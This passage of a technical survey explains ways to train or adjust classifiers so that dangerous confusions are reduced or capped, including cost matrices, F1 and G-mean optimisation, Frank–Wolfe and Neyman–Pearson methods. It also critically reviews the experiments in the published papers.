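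When $G$ is diagonal, $M$ is the identity matrix and the loss uses only logit adjustment. This serves the same purpose as class weights but acts inside the softmax, which helps in large networks, where multiplicative weights tend to lose their effect. Rangwani and colleagues use this simpler form to raise the recall of the worst class. They need the full loss for goals such as raising average recall while giving every class a minimum share of the predictions. In both cases they recalculate $G$ during training.

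The guarantee applies to a model trained on unlimited data. Under the same conditions, ordinary cross-entropy gives the true probabilities, and the minimum-expected-cost rule turns them into the same decisions. Any advantage over that rule can therefore arise only when the data or the model is limited.

### Repairing a chosen pair of classes

A designer may want to remove one bad confusion from a trained classifier without starting again. In *Mitigating Risk in Neural Network Classifiers*, Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson use a risk rating to choose which confusions to treat. The rating combines how often each class will appear in use, how much harm the confusion would do, and how often trained networks make it. On CIFAR-10, nine of the 90 possible confusions were rated above the tolerated level.

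For each of the nine confusions, they trained 30 networks with extra weight on that confusion. Their text describes a penalty on the pair of classes, but the formula they print weights only one class. The weighted networks were no safer on average. Their residual risk, a measure of how far the confusions exceed the tolerated level, was 5.45, compared with 5.17 for 30 ordinary networks. Each network targeted only one confusion, which could easily make the others worse, and the measure adds up all of them. Combining ten networks of both kinds cut residual risk to 0.23 and raised the F1 score from 0.79 to 0.85. But they did not test a combination of only ordinary networks, so the improvement may have come from combining networks and not from the weights.

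Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization*, compared five ways to reduce confusion between a chosen pair of classes. One is a loss that gives extra weight to images the model currently confuses between the two classes, much like the multipliers in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*. Another needs no retraining and multiplies the model's outputs for the two classes by a number below 1.

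On a dataset of everyday scenes, in which one image can have several labels, the original network often reported both a person and a bus when only one was there. Further training with the ordinary loss left this confusion at 0.233. The weighted loss reduced it to 0.124, and scaling the original network's outputs reduced it to 0.116, both with almost no change in average precision.

The weighted loss failed on CIFAR-10, where it targeted confusion between cats and dogs. All three networks confused the two slightly more than they did after ordinary further training. Training was unstable on both CIFAR datasets, and on CIFAR-100 the network favoured one of the two target classes in one pass through the data and the other in the next. A loss whose weights change whenever a prediction flips could well cause this, though Zhong and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

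A third method pushes the two classes apart in the network's internal representation. It cut the confusion between people and buses to 0.008, but nearly doubled the confusion between women and handbags in another test. None of the five methods worked best in every test.

Scaling the outputs was more reliable, but partly because Zhong and colleagues measure success by counting only cats taken for dogs and dogs taken for cats. Lowering both outputs moves doubtful images to some third class, which removes them from the count without classifying them correctly. Their confusion matrices show that cats and dogs were more often mistaken for other animals and objects afterwards. This is an improvement if the original confusion is much worse than the new ones, as when the wrong label is insulting. It would not help if a car's classifier stopped labelling pedestrians as vehicles but labelled them as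 background instead.

*RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights of a trained vision transformer to repair targeted errors. It scores the weights in the last block by how much they seem to contribute to the targeted error and selects 472 of them (0.01% of that layer's weights). An evolutionary search then combines and alters candidate values for these weights, keeping those that fix targeted errors without breaking correct predictions. An error counts as repaired only if the new prediction is correct. A repair takes about eight minutes on average.

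Over 18 test cases, covering chosen pairs of classes and single classes with many errors, the method repaired 74.7% of the targeted errors and broke 1.5% of the correct predictions. The best result was for the most frequent confusion between two classes of CIFAR-100, where the figures were 95.2% and 0.9%. But the test set contained 21 such errors and about 9,100 correct predictions, so the method repaired 20 predictions and broke about 80.

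That trade-off is worthwhile only if the repaired confusion is at least four times as harmful as the new errors, unless the edit also fixed other mistakes. Ishimoto and colleagues call it reasonable without comparing the harms, and their search doesn't compare them either. The search adds the average score on correct images to ten times the average score on targeted errors. In this case there were 19 targeted errors and roughly 9,000 correct images, so one repaired image counts as much as several thousand broken ones. That ratio comes mostly from the sizes of the two groups, not from any estimate of harm.

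## Objectives that score the whole confusion matrix

The losses and repairs described so far score each image separately and add up the results. Some common measures of a classifier can't be calculated that way, because the value of correcting one mistake depends on how many others the classifier makes. Researchers call these measures non-decomposable, and optimizing them requires different training methods.

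### Why F1 and worst-class recall are not sums

The F1 score of a class is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of pedestrians labelled correctly, $FN$ the number labelled as something else, and $FP$ the number of other images labelled as pedestrians. Model A has $TP = 80$, $FN = 20$ and $FP = 5$, so its F1 is 0.865. Removing one false positive would raise F1 by 0.0047. If the model had 105 false positives, removing one would raise it by only 0.0020. A sum of per-example losses would have to improve by the same amount in both cases, because the image and its label are the same.

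The geometric mean of recalls, or G-mean, is the $n$th root of the product of the recalls of all $n$ classes. With two classes and a recall of 0.95 on the common one, raising the other recall from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.015 to the G-mean, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 0.005. Worst-class recall favors the weakest class even more, since correcting errors in other classes does not raise it.

The difficulty arises with precision and F1, which divide by a number that depends on the classifier's predictions, and with the G-mean, which multiplies recalls together. Average recall avoids it because the number of pedestrians in the data is fixed, so the metric is an ordinary sum in which each example is weighted by one over the size of its class. *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (Ramaswamy, Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2015) lists average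 recall as a linear function of the confusion matrix.

These scores can disagree about which model is better:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Pedestrian F1 | 0.865 | 0.844 |
| G-mean of recalls | 0.913 | 0.964 |
| Worst-class recall | 0.80 | 0.94 |

F1 favours Model A, which mistakes ten times as many pedestrians for empty road. A non-decomposable score is not necessarily a safer one.

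### When a safety aim needs such a score

A designer who knows how much harm each confusion causes doesn't need any of these scores, because they can add up the expected harm and minimize it directly. The scores are useful when the aim is something other than low average harm. For example, someone building a hazard detector may be unable to say how many missed fires are as bad as one missed gas leak, but may still want no hazard to be neglected. Worst-class recall measures this directly. It is also a lower bound on accuracy when the mix of classes is unknown, because accuracy under any mix is a weighted average of the class recalls. This bound holds as long as the cases within each class stay the same.

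Precision, the proportion of alarms that are real, matters when people have to act on the alarms. If guards stop responding once most alarms are false, the designer needs to control this ratio.

The G-mean and worst-class recall use only the diagonal of the confusion matrix, so a pedestrian misclassified as a vehicle lowers them as much as one misclassified as background. To penalize only the second error, a designer can replace pedestrian recall with one minus the fraction of pedestrians misclassified as background. The methods below also work with this replacement.

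### Minimising the norm of the error matrix

One way to turn a whole table of errors into a single number is to measure the size of the matrix. Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification*, take the row-normalised confusion matrix and set its diagonal to zero, which leaves a matrix $E$ of error rates. They measure its size by the operator norm:

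$$\|E\| = \max_{v \ne 0} \frac{\|E^{\mathsf T} v\|_2}{\|v\|_2}$$

If $v$ lists the share of cases in each class, then $E^{\mathsf T}v$ lists, for each label, the share of cases that wrongly receive it. The norm is the largest factor by which $E$ can stretch any such list, with length measured as the root of the sum of squares. The norm is zero for a perfect classifier.

The norm also limits the total error rate. With $K$ classes in shares $\pi$, the error rate is the sum of the entries of $E^{\mathsf T}\pi$. The sum of $K$ non-negative numbers is at most $\sqrt K$ times their length, and the length of $\pi$ is at most 1, so

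$$\text{error rate} \le \sqrt{K}\,\|E\|$$

Models A and B have norms of 0.201 and 0.051, so the bound puts their error rates below 35% and 9%, although both are 4%. The norm ranks the models in the right order because it uses rates within each class, and Model A's 20% miss rate dominates its matrix.

The ranking depends on the size of that error rate, not on its danger. With two classes, the norm is the larger of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. A classifier that misses 2% of dangerous cases and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones has the same norm as one with these rates reversed. The same holds for any number of classes, since swapping a matrix's rows and columns leaves its norm unchanged. For the norm to reflect danger, a designer has to first multiply each entry of $E$ by a weight that represents how dangerous that error is.

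Koço and Capponi (2013), in *On multi-class learning through the minimization of the confusion matrix norm*, built a training algorithm on this idea, called CoMBo. The norm is hard to minimise directly, so they replaced it with simpler quantities that are at least as large:

1. The squared norm is at most the sum of the squared entries of $E$.
2. Every entry is at most 1, so that sum is at most the sum of the entries themselves, which is the sum of the error rates of all the classes.
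3. Each error counts as 0 or 1, which gives no gradient, so an exponential function of the classifier's scores $f$ takes its place.

The final loss is

$$\sum_x \sum_{j \ne y} \frac{1}{m_y}\, e^{f_j(x) - f_y(x)}$$

where $y$ is the true class of example $x$ and $m_y$ is the number of training examples in that class. CoMBo minimises this loss by boosting, which adds small decision trees one at a time and concentrates each new tree on the examples that the earlier ones get wrong.

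The loss no longer contains the norm. It is a sum over examples, each weighted by the inverse of its class's size. Koço and Capponi note that a designer could also multiply each term by a penalty for the pair of classes involved, but their experiments didn't include such penalties.

They compared CoMBo with AdaBoost.MM, the same boosting method without the class weights. The biggest difference was on a dataset called Connect, which has 67,557 examples in three unequal classes. CoMBo cut the norm from 0.670 to 0.308 and raised the G-mean from 0.497 to 0.703, but accuracy fell from 80.5% to 72.8%. The confusion matrices for this dataset give these error rates:

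| Class | Share of examples | AdaBoost.MM | CoMBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 66% | 6.6% | 21.5% |
| Middle | 25% | 29.4% | 25.9% |
| Smallest | 10% | 83.5% | 31.5% |

Over the whole dataset, these rates mean about 6,600 more errors in the largest class and 3,900 fewer in the other two. (The CoMBo column implies an accuracy of about 76%, so it probably comes from one of the better runs.) This exchange is good if the smallest class is the dangerous one, but CoMBo would have made the same exchange if the largest class had been the dangerous one.

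Compared with two boosting methods that resample the training data, CoMBo had the highest G-mean on three of eight datasets and the lowest on the other five. Koço and Capponi suggest that its advantage grows with the imbalance between classes. But on Yeast, where the largest class has 93 times as many examples as the smallest, CoMBo's G-mean was 0.107, while the other two methods had 0.237 and 0.140.

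Morvant and colleagues studied how far the norm measured on training data can be trusted. Their result covers a classifier that picks one member of a weighted collection at random for each prediction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured matrix $E_S$ and the true matrix $E$ satisfy

$$\|E_S - E\| \le \sqrt{\frac{8K}{m_{\min} - 8K}\left[\mathrm{KL} + \ln\frac{m_{\min}}{4\delta}\right]}$$

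where $m_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest class and KL measures how far training has moved the weights from their starting values. The total number of examples doesn't appear. With three classes, 100 pedestrians, 95% confidence and the most favourable value of KL, which is zero, the bound is 1.40. That is useless, since the norm of a three-class error matrix can hardly be larger. With 10,000 examples in the smallest class, the bound is 0.16. More pictures of empty road would not tighten it.

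### Soft confusion matrices

A neural network learns from gradients, but the counts in a confusion matrix have no useful gradient. A small change in the network's parameters usually changes no predicted class, so the counts stay the same and the gradient is zero. Where a prediction changes, the counts jump and the gradient is undefined.

A soft confusion matrix avoids this by adding up probabilities instead of predictions:

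$$\tilde C_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x:\,y=i} p_j(x)$$

A pedestrian image with probabilities of 0.665 for pedestrian, 0.090 for vehicle and 0.245 for background adds those three amounts to the pedestrian row of $\tilde C$, instead of the single 1 it would add to an ordinary confusion matrix. F1 or the G-mean calculated from $\tilde C$ is a smooth function of the network's parameters. When the objective is expected harm, this method is the same as training on expected cost, so its gradients also fade when the network is confidently wrong.

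The soft matrix can also differ greatly from the actual one. If a network gives every pedestrian image a probability of 0.45 for pedestrian and 0.55 for background, its soft recall is 0.45 but its actual recall is zero.

*Aligning Multiclass Neural Network Classifier Criterion with Task Performance Metrics* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents Evaluation Aligned Surrogate Training (EAST), a method meant to close this gap. For each image, EAST sets a threshold $\tau$ halfway between the two largest probabilities. In the example above, $\tau$ is (0.665 + 0.245)/2 = 0.455. Only the most probable class can exceed this threshold, so a step function that outputs 1 above $\tau$ and 0 below it reproduces the usual prediction for any number of classes. A fixed threshold of 0.5 can fail to do this with three or more classes, because the largest probability can be below 0.5.

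EAST then replaces the step with three connected straight lines, a steep one around $\tau$ and a gentler one on each side. A temperature $T$ of at most 0.4 controls their shape. The function equals $T$ at the bottom of the steep part, 0.5 at $\tau$ and $1-T$ at the top. With $T = 0.1$, a class that scores well above the threshold counts as at least 0.9 of a prediction, and one that scores well below it as at most 0.1.

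EAST gradually lowers $T$ during training, a process called annealing. At a high temperature, the gentle lines have enough slope to correct images far from the threshold. At a low temperature, the soft matrix is close to the real one, but those lines are nearly flat, so most of the gradient comes from images near the threshold. Annealing therefore provides better gradients early in training and a more accurate objective later. Li and colleagues prove that the surrogate approaches the chosen metric and that the trained parameters converge to values that optimise it. They report that EAST beat cross-entropy and earlier surrogate losses in many of their tests.

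Rare classes cause a further difficulty. Training programs estimate gradients from small batches, which works for cross-entropy because the average of the batch losses is the loss over all the data. It doesn't work for a ratio or a product. If a dangerous class makes up 1% of the data, the chance that a batch of 64 contains none of it is

$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

In a batch with no dangerous cases, recall for the dangerous class is zero divided by zero. F1 is zero whatever the network predicts, so its gradient is also zero, and training on the batch doesn't teach the network to avoid false alarms. Another 34% of batches contain exactly one dangerous case, so recall depends entirely on that image.

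Averaging over many batches doesn't remove the error. Suppose recall on the common class is 0.95 in every batch, while recall on the rare class is 1 in half the batches and 0 in the other half. The batch G-means are 0.975 and 0, which average 0.487, but the G-mean over all the data is 0.689. Training on the average of batch scores therefore optimises a different quantity from the one the designer chose.

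Larger batches help, but a batch needs 459 examples to have a 99% chance of including even one dangerous case. Putting a fixed number of each class in every batch works for scores based on recall, but for F1 the soft counts would need reweighting to match the real mix of classes. Another option is to keep a running estimate of the matrix over many recent batches, though the older batches reflect an earlier version of the network.

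### Turning one objective into a series of cost matrices

The third method doesn't need a gradient through the network. Narasimhan and colleagues consider the set of all confusion matrices that some classifier could achieve on a given problem. Nobody can list this set, but it has two useful properties. First, it is convex. For example, if two classifiers have matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$, tossing a coin for each image to decide which one to use gives the matrix halfway between them. Second, the matrix in the set with the lowest expected cost is easy to find using just the minimum-expected-cost rule.

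These properties suit the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimising a smooth curved function over a convex set. The designer first trains a class-probability model in the ordinary way. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the current classifier's confusion matrix.
2. Calculate the gradient of the objective with respect to each entry of that matrix.
3. Use the gradient as a cost matrix, and find the classifier with the lowest expected cost.
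4. Mix the new classifier with the current one. In round $t$ the new one gets a weight of $2/(t+1)$.

The gradient gives the relative weights of the errors for the current classifier, and these weights change as the classifier changes. Step 3 finds the best classifier for the current weights. Step 4 moves only part of the way towards it because the weights would be different there.

One step for the G-mean shows how the costs arise. Suppose a common class makes up 0.9 of the cases and a rare one 0.1, and the current recalls are 0.95 and 0.50. The diagonal entries of the confusion matrix are then $C_{11} = 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$ and $C_{22} = 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.05$. The G-mean and its derivatives are

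$$G = \sqrt{\frac{C_{11}}{0.9}\cdot\frac{C_{22}}{0.1}} = 0.689, \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial C_{ii}} = \frac{G}{2\,C_{ii}}$$

The derivative is 0.403 for the common class and 6.89 for the rare one. A mistake removes a case from the diagonal, so these derivatives are the weights on an error in each class. Missing a rare case now counts 0.855/0.05 = 17.1 times as much as missing a common one. The class sizes contribute a factor of 9 and the difference in recall contributes a factor of 1.9. The new decision rule labels a case as rare when its probability of being rare is at least 1/18.1, or 5.5%.

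Suppose that rule has recalls of 0.80 and 0.85, and that this is the third round, so the new classifier gets a weight of one half. The mixture has recalls of 0.875 and 0.675 and a G-mean of 0.769. In the next round, the cost ratio falls to 11.7 because recall on the rare class has improved.

The G-mean uses only the diagonal of the confusion matrix, so its gradient gives one weight per class. An objective that includes the rate at which the model classifies pedestrians as background would also penalize that error separately.

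Frank–Wolfe needs a smooth objective. Worst-class recall is not smooth, because its gradient depends only on the class that is currently worst and changes abruptly when another class becomes the worst. In tests on this objective, Frank–Wolfe ended with a worse classifier than two slower-moving alternatives.

F1 needs another approach because it isn't concave, but as a ratio of two sums it allows a search by halving. To check whether any classifier has an F1 of at least $\gamma$, rearrange the inequality as

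$$2\,TP - \gamma\,(2\,TP + FP + FN) \ge 0$$

The left side is a sum over examples, so the minimum-expected-cost rule can maximize it. If the maximum is negative, $\gamma$ was too high. Each check halves the range that contains the best F1.

The same inequality explains why Model A scored higher on F1. For a given $\gamma$, it implies that a classifier should flag a case when $2p \ge \gamma$, so the best threshold for F1 is half the best achievable F1. When the best achievable F1 is 0.865, the threshold is 0.43, which corresponds to a miss being only 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For the threshold to correspond to a miss being 99 times as bad, the best achievable F1 would have to be 0.02. For the related $F_\beta$ score, the best threshold is the best achievable score divided by $1+\beta^2$ instead of 2. A large $\beta$ therefore lowers the threshold, but the implied weight of a miss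 relative to a false alarm still depends on how good the classifier is.

### Classifiers that toss a coin

Frank–Wolfe returns a mixture that picks one of its component classifiers at random for each input. In the G-mean example, if the new classifier finds every rare case that the old one finds, the mixture always finds 50% of the rare cases, finds another 35% half the time, and never finds the remaining 15%.

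The mixing is usually a by-product of the algorithm. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that a fixed classifier is optimal for ratios such as F1. The same holds for other objectives that improve with correct predictions and never improve with errors, provided that the class probabilities vary continuously across inputs. When inputs fall into a few groups whose members have identical features, choosing between classes at random can raise the score. For example, if all cases in two classes have the same features, any fixed rule puts them all in one class, so the worst-class recall is zero. Assigning each case by coin toss raises it to 0.5.

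Randomising between classifiers improves the score but doesn't clearly make the system safer. A pedestrian whose detection depends on the random draw may appear and disappear from one video frame to the next, and the Uber car in Tempe lost track of a woman's path because her label kept changing. Drawing one classifier for a whole journey would stop the flickering, but some journeys would then use the worse classifier throughout. Someone trying to get a banned image past a randomised filter can submit it again. Engineers investigating an accident also can't reproduce the decision unless the system recorded its random draw.

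A designer can often avoid this by keeping only the classifier from the last cost matrix and measuring its score. In the example above, the new classifier alone has a G-mean of 0.825, higher than the mixture's. If the algorithm has converged and the conditions for a fixed optimum hold, the score should drop little, if at all. But with hard limits on some error rates, the best classifier may have to be a mixture.

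### Experiments with the iterative method

Narasimhan and colleagues tested their algorithms on the harmonic mean of recalls, which drops even more than the G-mean when a classifier neglects a class. The table shows the loss, one minus that mean, averaged over ten random splits of each dataset. A loss of 1 means the classifier recognised no examples of at least one class. The surrogate method trains a new model on smooth approximations of the objective, while the other methods adjust the decisions of the same linear probability model.

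| Dataset (classes) | Most probable class | Weighted by class rarity | Surrogate training | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (12) | 1.000 | 0.890 | 0.824 | 0.816 |
| PageBlock (5) | 0.416 | 0.130 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| MACHO (8) | 0.210 | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.124 |
| SatImage (6) | 0.279 | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.171 |
| CovType (7) | 1.000 | 0.507 | 0.469 | 0.463 |

Frank–Wolfe beat the usual decision rule on every dataset, but simple weights based on class rarity achieved most of the gain. Its improvement over those weights was clearest on Abalone and CovType. On PageBlock, MACHO and SatImage, the improvement was smaller than the variation between splits.

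Weighting by rarity is less reliable for other objectives. With a multiclass version of F1, it raised the loss on CovType from 0.548 to 0.625, while the halving search lowered the loss to 0.403. On MACHO and SatImage, the halving search did no better than picking the most probable class.

An image test used ResNet-50 on 55 classes from CIFAR-100, five of them ten times as large as the rest. Frank–Wolfe lowered the harmonic-mean loss on test images from 0.709 to 0.564, while total error rose from 43.7% to 48.1%. On the training images, the loss after Frank–Wolfe was only 0.323. Large networks perform much better on images they have seen, so a confusion matrix measured on those images gives misleading recalls and therefore misleading costs. The theory assumes separate data for the probability model and the confusion matrix. Narasimhan and colleagues used the same data for both and report that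 this didn't hurt in practice, but a designer with a very large network has good reason to use separate data.

### What the guarantees cover

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that the best classifier for many of these objectives minimises expected cost, with costs given by the objective's gradient at the best achievable confusion matrix. That matrix is unknown in advance, and the time for a brute-force search over cost matrices grows exponentially with the number of entries. The iterative method avoids this search and is still consistent.

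For one of their algorithms, Narasimhan and colleagues bound the shortfall from the best score by two terms. The first is the average error in the estimated class probabilities. The second comes from estimating the confusion matrix on a finite sample, and it shrinks with the square root of the sample size and grows with the number of matrix entries the objective uses. Consistency therefore requires a model that can learn the true probabilities. A linear model usually can't, however much data it has, and the bound then never falls to zero.

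Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, study two-class scores that are ratios of sums, such as F1, when the classifier must come from a restricted family. They compare a classifier with the best one in that family rather than the best possible classifier overall. The distinction matters because changing the threshold shifts a linear classifier's boundary but cannot rotate it. In a simulated example with two features, the best line for $F_{0.5}$, which favours precision, had a clearly different slope from the line that ordinary training produced, so no threshold could turn one into the other.

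Their algorithm, METRO, writes the score to be minimised as a ratio $A/B$ and guesses the score's best value, $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed, $A - \lambda B$ is a sum of per-example costs, as in the halving search. METRO then trains a new model on a smooth loss with those costs, whereas the halving search only adjusts decisions. METRO repeats this for different values of $\lambda$ and keeps the model with the best score.

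The guarantee for a finite sample is that, with high probability, METRO's score is within $4\varepsilon/b$ of the best in the family, where $b$ is the smallest value $B$ can take. $\varepsilon$ grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with more data, though part of it can remain if the family fits the problem badly. For F1, $b$ can be as small as the share of positive cases. If 1% of cases are dangerous, the bound is 400 times $\varepsilon$, so it is weakest for the rare dangerous cases that motivate these scores. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that $\varepsilon$ may also be large for overparameterised models, which can fit every training example.

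They tested METRO with a small neural network on pairs of classes from three image datasets. $F_{1.5}$ gives recall more weight than precision.

| Score and dataset | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, best threshold | Weighted loss, best threshold | METRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F_1$, CIFAR-10 | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.919 | 0.936 |
| $F_1$, CIFAR-100 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.941 |
| $F_1$, SVHN | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.971 |
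| $F_{1.5}$, CIFAR-10 | 0.923 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.946 |
| $F_{1.5}$, CIFAR-100 | 0.928 | 0.933 | 0.935 | 0.945 |
| $F_{1.5}$, SVHN | 0.968 | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.977 |

METRO came first in every row, by 0.003 to 0.017. On CIFAR-100 the margin was smaller than the variation between its five runs. Part of the gain may be unrelated to F1, because METRO adds a constant to every cost, including the costs of correct answers, to keep them all positive. With the constant that Mao and colleagues suggest and an F1 of 0.9, the loss treats a positive image as if its label were only 70% positive. This resembles strong label smoothing, and the experiment didn't test its effect separately.

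The paper also reports large gains on the Jaccard coefficient, $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$, but those figures are unreliable. A classifier with an F1 of 0.90 must have a Jaccard coefficient of 0.82, yet the table gives 0.47 for ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The printed formula has true negatives in the denominator instead of false positives, so a classifier that labels everything positive gets a perfect score.

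## Setting a limit on a dangerous error

A designer who can't say how many false alarms one missed pedestrian is worth may still be able to state the highest acceptable rate of missed pedestrians. The designer can then cap the miss rate at that level and minimise the other errors. This avoids having to choose a weight for misses relative to other errors, although the cap implies one.

### The two-class problem

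Neyman–Pearson classification takes its name from two statisticians, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who solved the same problem for hypothesis tests in the 1930s. Among all classifiers with a miss rate of at most $\alpha$, it looks for the one with the lowest false-alarm rate. (Papers on the subject usually call the capped error the type I error.)

Let $f_D(x)$ and $f_H(x)$ be the densities of an input $x$ among dangerous and harmless cases. Labelling $x$ harmless avoids false alarms in proportion to $f_H(x)$ and uses up the allowance of misses in proportion to $f_D(x)$. The best classifier therefore spends the allowance where it avoids the most false alarms:

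$$\text{label } x \text{ harmless if } \frac{f_H(x)}{f_D(x)} > k$$

with $k$ set so that the miss rate is exactly $\alpha$. To see that no other rule does better, let $a(x)$ be 1 where this rule labels $x$ harmless and 0 elsewhere, and let $b(x)$ be the same for any other rule that meets the cap. The product $(a-b)(f_H - k f_D)$ is never negative, because $a$ is 1 exactly where the second bracket is positive. Adding it up over all inputs gives

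$$\text{false alarms}(b) - \text{false alarms}(a) \ge k\,\bigl(\alpha - \text{misses}(b)\bigr) \ge 0$$

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives an example in which each case has one score. Scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for dangerous cases and on 2 for harmless ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two classes are equally common, the most accurate rule labels a case harmless when its score is above 1, and it misses 16% of dangerous cases. Capping this miss rate at 5% moves the cutoff to 1.65 and raises the false-alarm rate from 16% to 36%.

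The capped rule doesn't depend on how common each class is. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) calculates that if harmless cases become twice as common as dangerous ones, the cutoff of the most accurate rule drops to 0.65 and the rule misses 25.7% of dangerous cases. The capped rule still misses 5%.

What changes instead is the price. The minimum-expected-cost rule also compares $f_H/f_D$ with a constant, so every $k$ corresponds to a cost ratio:

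$$\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} = k\,\frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{dangerous})}$$

At the 5% cap, $k$ is 3.6. The designer therefore treats a miss as 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm when the classes are equally common, and as 7.3 times as bad when harmless cases are twice as common as dangerous ones.

### A separate cap for each confusion

Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, extend the problem to any number of classes. Let $R_{ij}$ be the row-normalised rate at which the classifier takes class $i$ for class $j$. In the most general version, the designer picks a set $\mathcal{A}$ of confusions, gives each one its own cap and minimises a weighted sum of all the error rates:

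$$\min \sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij} R_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_{ij} \le \alpha_{ij} \text{ for } (i,j) \in \mathcal{A}$$

A car maker could cap the rate of mistaking pedestrians for background at 1% and vehicles for background at 3%, and leave the other four types of confusion uncapped.

The standard way to handle such caps is to give each one a multiplier $\lambda_{ij} \ge 0$, which charges for exceeding the cap:

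$$\sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij} R_{ij} + \sum_{\mathcal{A}} \lambda_{ij}(R_{ij} - \alpha_{ij}) = \sum_{i \ne j} (w_{ij} + \lambda_{ij}) R_{ij} - \sum_{\mathcal{A}} \lambda_{ij}\alpha_{ij}$$

Uncapped confusions have a multiplier of zero. The last sum doesn't depend on the classifier. Since $R_{ij}$ is the joint share $C_{ij}$ divided by the prevalence $\pi_i$ of the true class, the rest is an expected harm with the cost matrix

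$$L_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij} + \lambda_{ij}}{\pi_i}$$

Each cap therefore adds $\lambda_{ij}/\pi_i$ to the cost of one confusion and leaves the other costs unchanged. If every error initially costs 1 and pedestrians make up 10% of images, a multiplier of 2 on the cap for pedestrians classified as background raises the cost of that confusion to 21.

We can find how many false alarms are added for each miss avoided without any multipliers, by comparing two caps as we would any two operating points. On Baygin and colleagues' 2,000 test cases, tightening the cap on misses from 8% to 5% avoids 6 misses and adds 108 false alarms, or 18 for each miss avoided.

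Narasimhan and colleagues similarly use a series of cost matrices to handle limits on general functions of the confusion matrix, such as precision.

### Finding the multipliers

For any fixed multipliers, the minimum-expected-cost rule gives the classifier with the lowest penalised total, $G(\lambda)$. This total never exceeds the best result achievable under the caps, because a classifier that meets the caps has $R_{ij} - \alpha_{ij} \le 0$, so the penalty terms cannot raise its total. Tian and Feng therefore search for the multipliers that maximise $G$.

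Where it is defined, the slope of $G$ with respect to $\lambda_{ij}$ is $R_{ij} - \alpha_{ij}$. Raising a multiplier therefore increases $G$ when the classifier exceeds the cap and decreases $G$ when the classifier is below it. At the maximum, a confusion either is exactly at its cap or has a multiplier of zero, which means that the cap does not affect the optimum. The search tries steps up and down in each multiplier and keeps those that increase $G$.

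Tian and Feng estimate $G$ in two ways. NPMC-CX trains a probability model and calculates the error rates from the model's own probabilities, which uses all the data but relies on the model being right. NPMC-ER trains the model on half of the data and counts actual errors on the other half.

Sometimes no classifier can meet all the caps. In the bell-curve example, a classifier with a miss rate of at most 5% has a false-alarm rate of at least 36%, so it can't also meet a 20% cap on false alarms. If the multiplier on misses stays at 3.6 times the multiplier on false alarms, $G$ grows by at least 0.16, the gap between 36% and 20%, for each unit of the false-alarm multiplier. Tian and Feng scale the weights $w_{ij}$ to add up to 1, so no classifier's weighted error can exceed 1. When $G$ passes 1, which happens here by the time the false-alarm multiplier reaches about 6, the algorithm reports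 that the caps are incompatible.

This test is reliable only if the estimate of $G$ is reliable. The theory also assumes that some set of multipliers yields a classifier within the caps. This assumption can fail when many cases have identical features and only a random mixture of classifiers would meet the caps.

### Experiments with multiclass caps

Tian and Feng's theory covers limits on single confusions, where one particular class is mistaken for another, but their experiments only cap the total error rate of a class.

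The first simulation has three classes, each following a normal distribution in five dimensions. The aim is to minimise errors in class 2 while capping the error rate at 5% for class 1 and 1% for class 3. Over 500 repetitions, with 1,000 to 9,000 training examples and four kinds of model, both algorithms kept the error rates close to the caps, while ordinary classifiers did not.

The published class means are enough to calculate how the caps affect errors on class 2. The most accurate classifier mislabels about 8% of class 1, 5% of class 3 and at most 15% of class 2. Getting 99% of class 3 right requires labeling at least 20% of class 2 as class 3, and getting 95% of class 1 right requires labeling at least 12% of class 2 as class 1. Any classifier that meets both caps therefore mislabels at least 32% of class 2.

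A second simulation had four classes and caps of 4% and 8%. Both algorithms again came close to the caps, but most versions sometimes reported that the caps were impossible to meet when the training set was small.

The results on real data were less consistent. One test used measurements of 13,611 dried beans of seven varieties and capped the error rates for three of them at 5%, 1% and 3%. Ordinary classifiers met only the 1% cap, which applied to the Bombay variety. NPMC-CX exceeded the 5% cap when it used a random forest, probably because it trained the forest and chose the multipliers on the same beans. NPMC-ER's error rates on Bombay varied widely when it used a support vector machine. It had only about 26 Bombay beans for counting errors, so a single mistake changed the measured rate by about 4 percentage points, four times the cap.

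The dementia dataset was even smaller, with 302 patients, 89 of whom had Alzheimer's disease. The caps were 10% on errors for patients without dementia and 2% on errors for those with Alzheimer's. Several versions of Tian and Feng's algorithms exceeded a cap, and one often found no solution. Tian and Feng then created artificial patients by interpolating between real ones until the training set was five times as large, and every version met the caps. Artificial patients may make the estimates more stable, but they add no independent evidence about how often the classifier fails on real patients.

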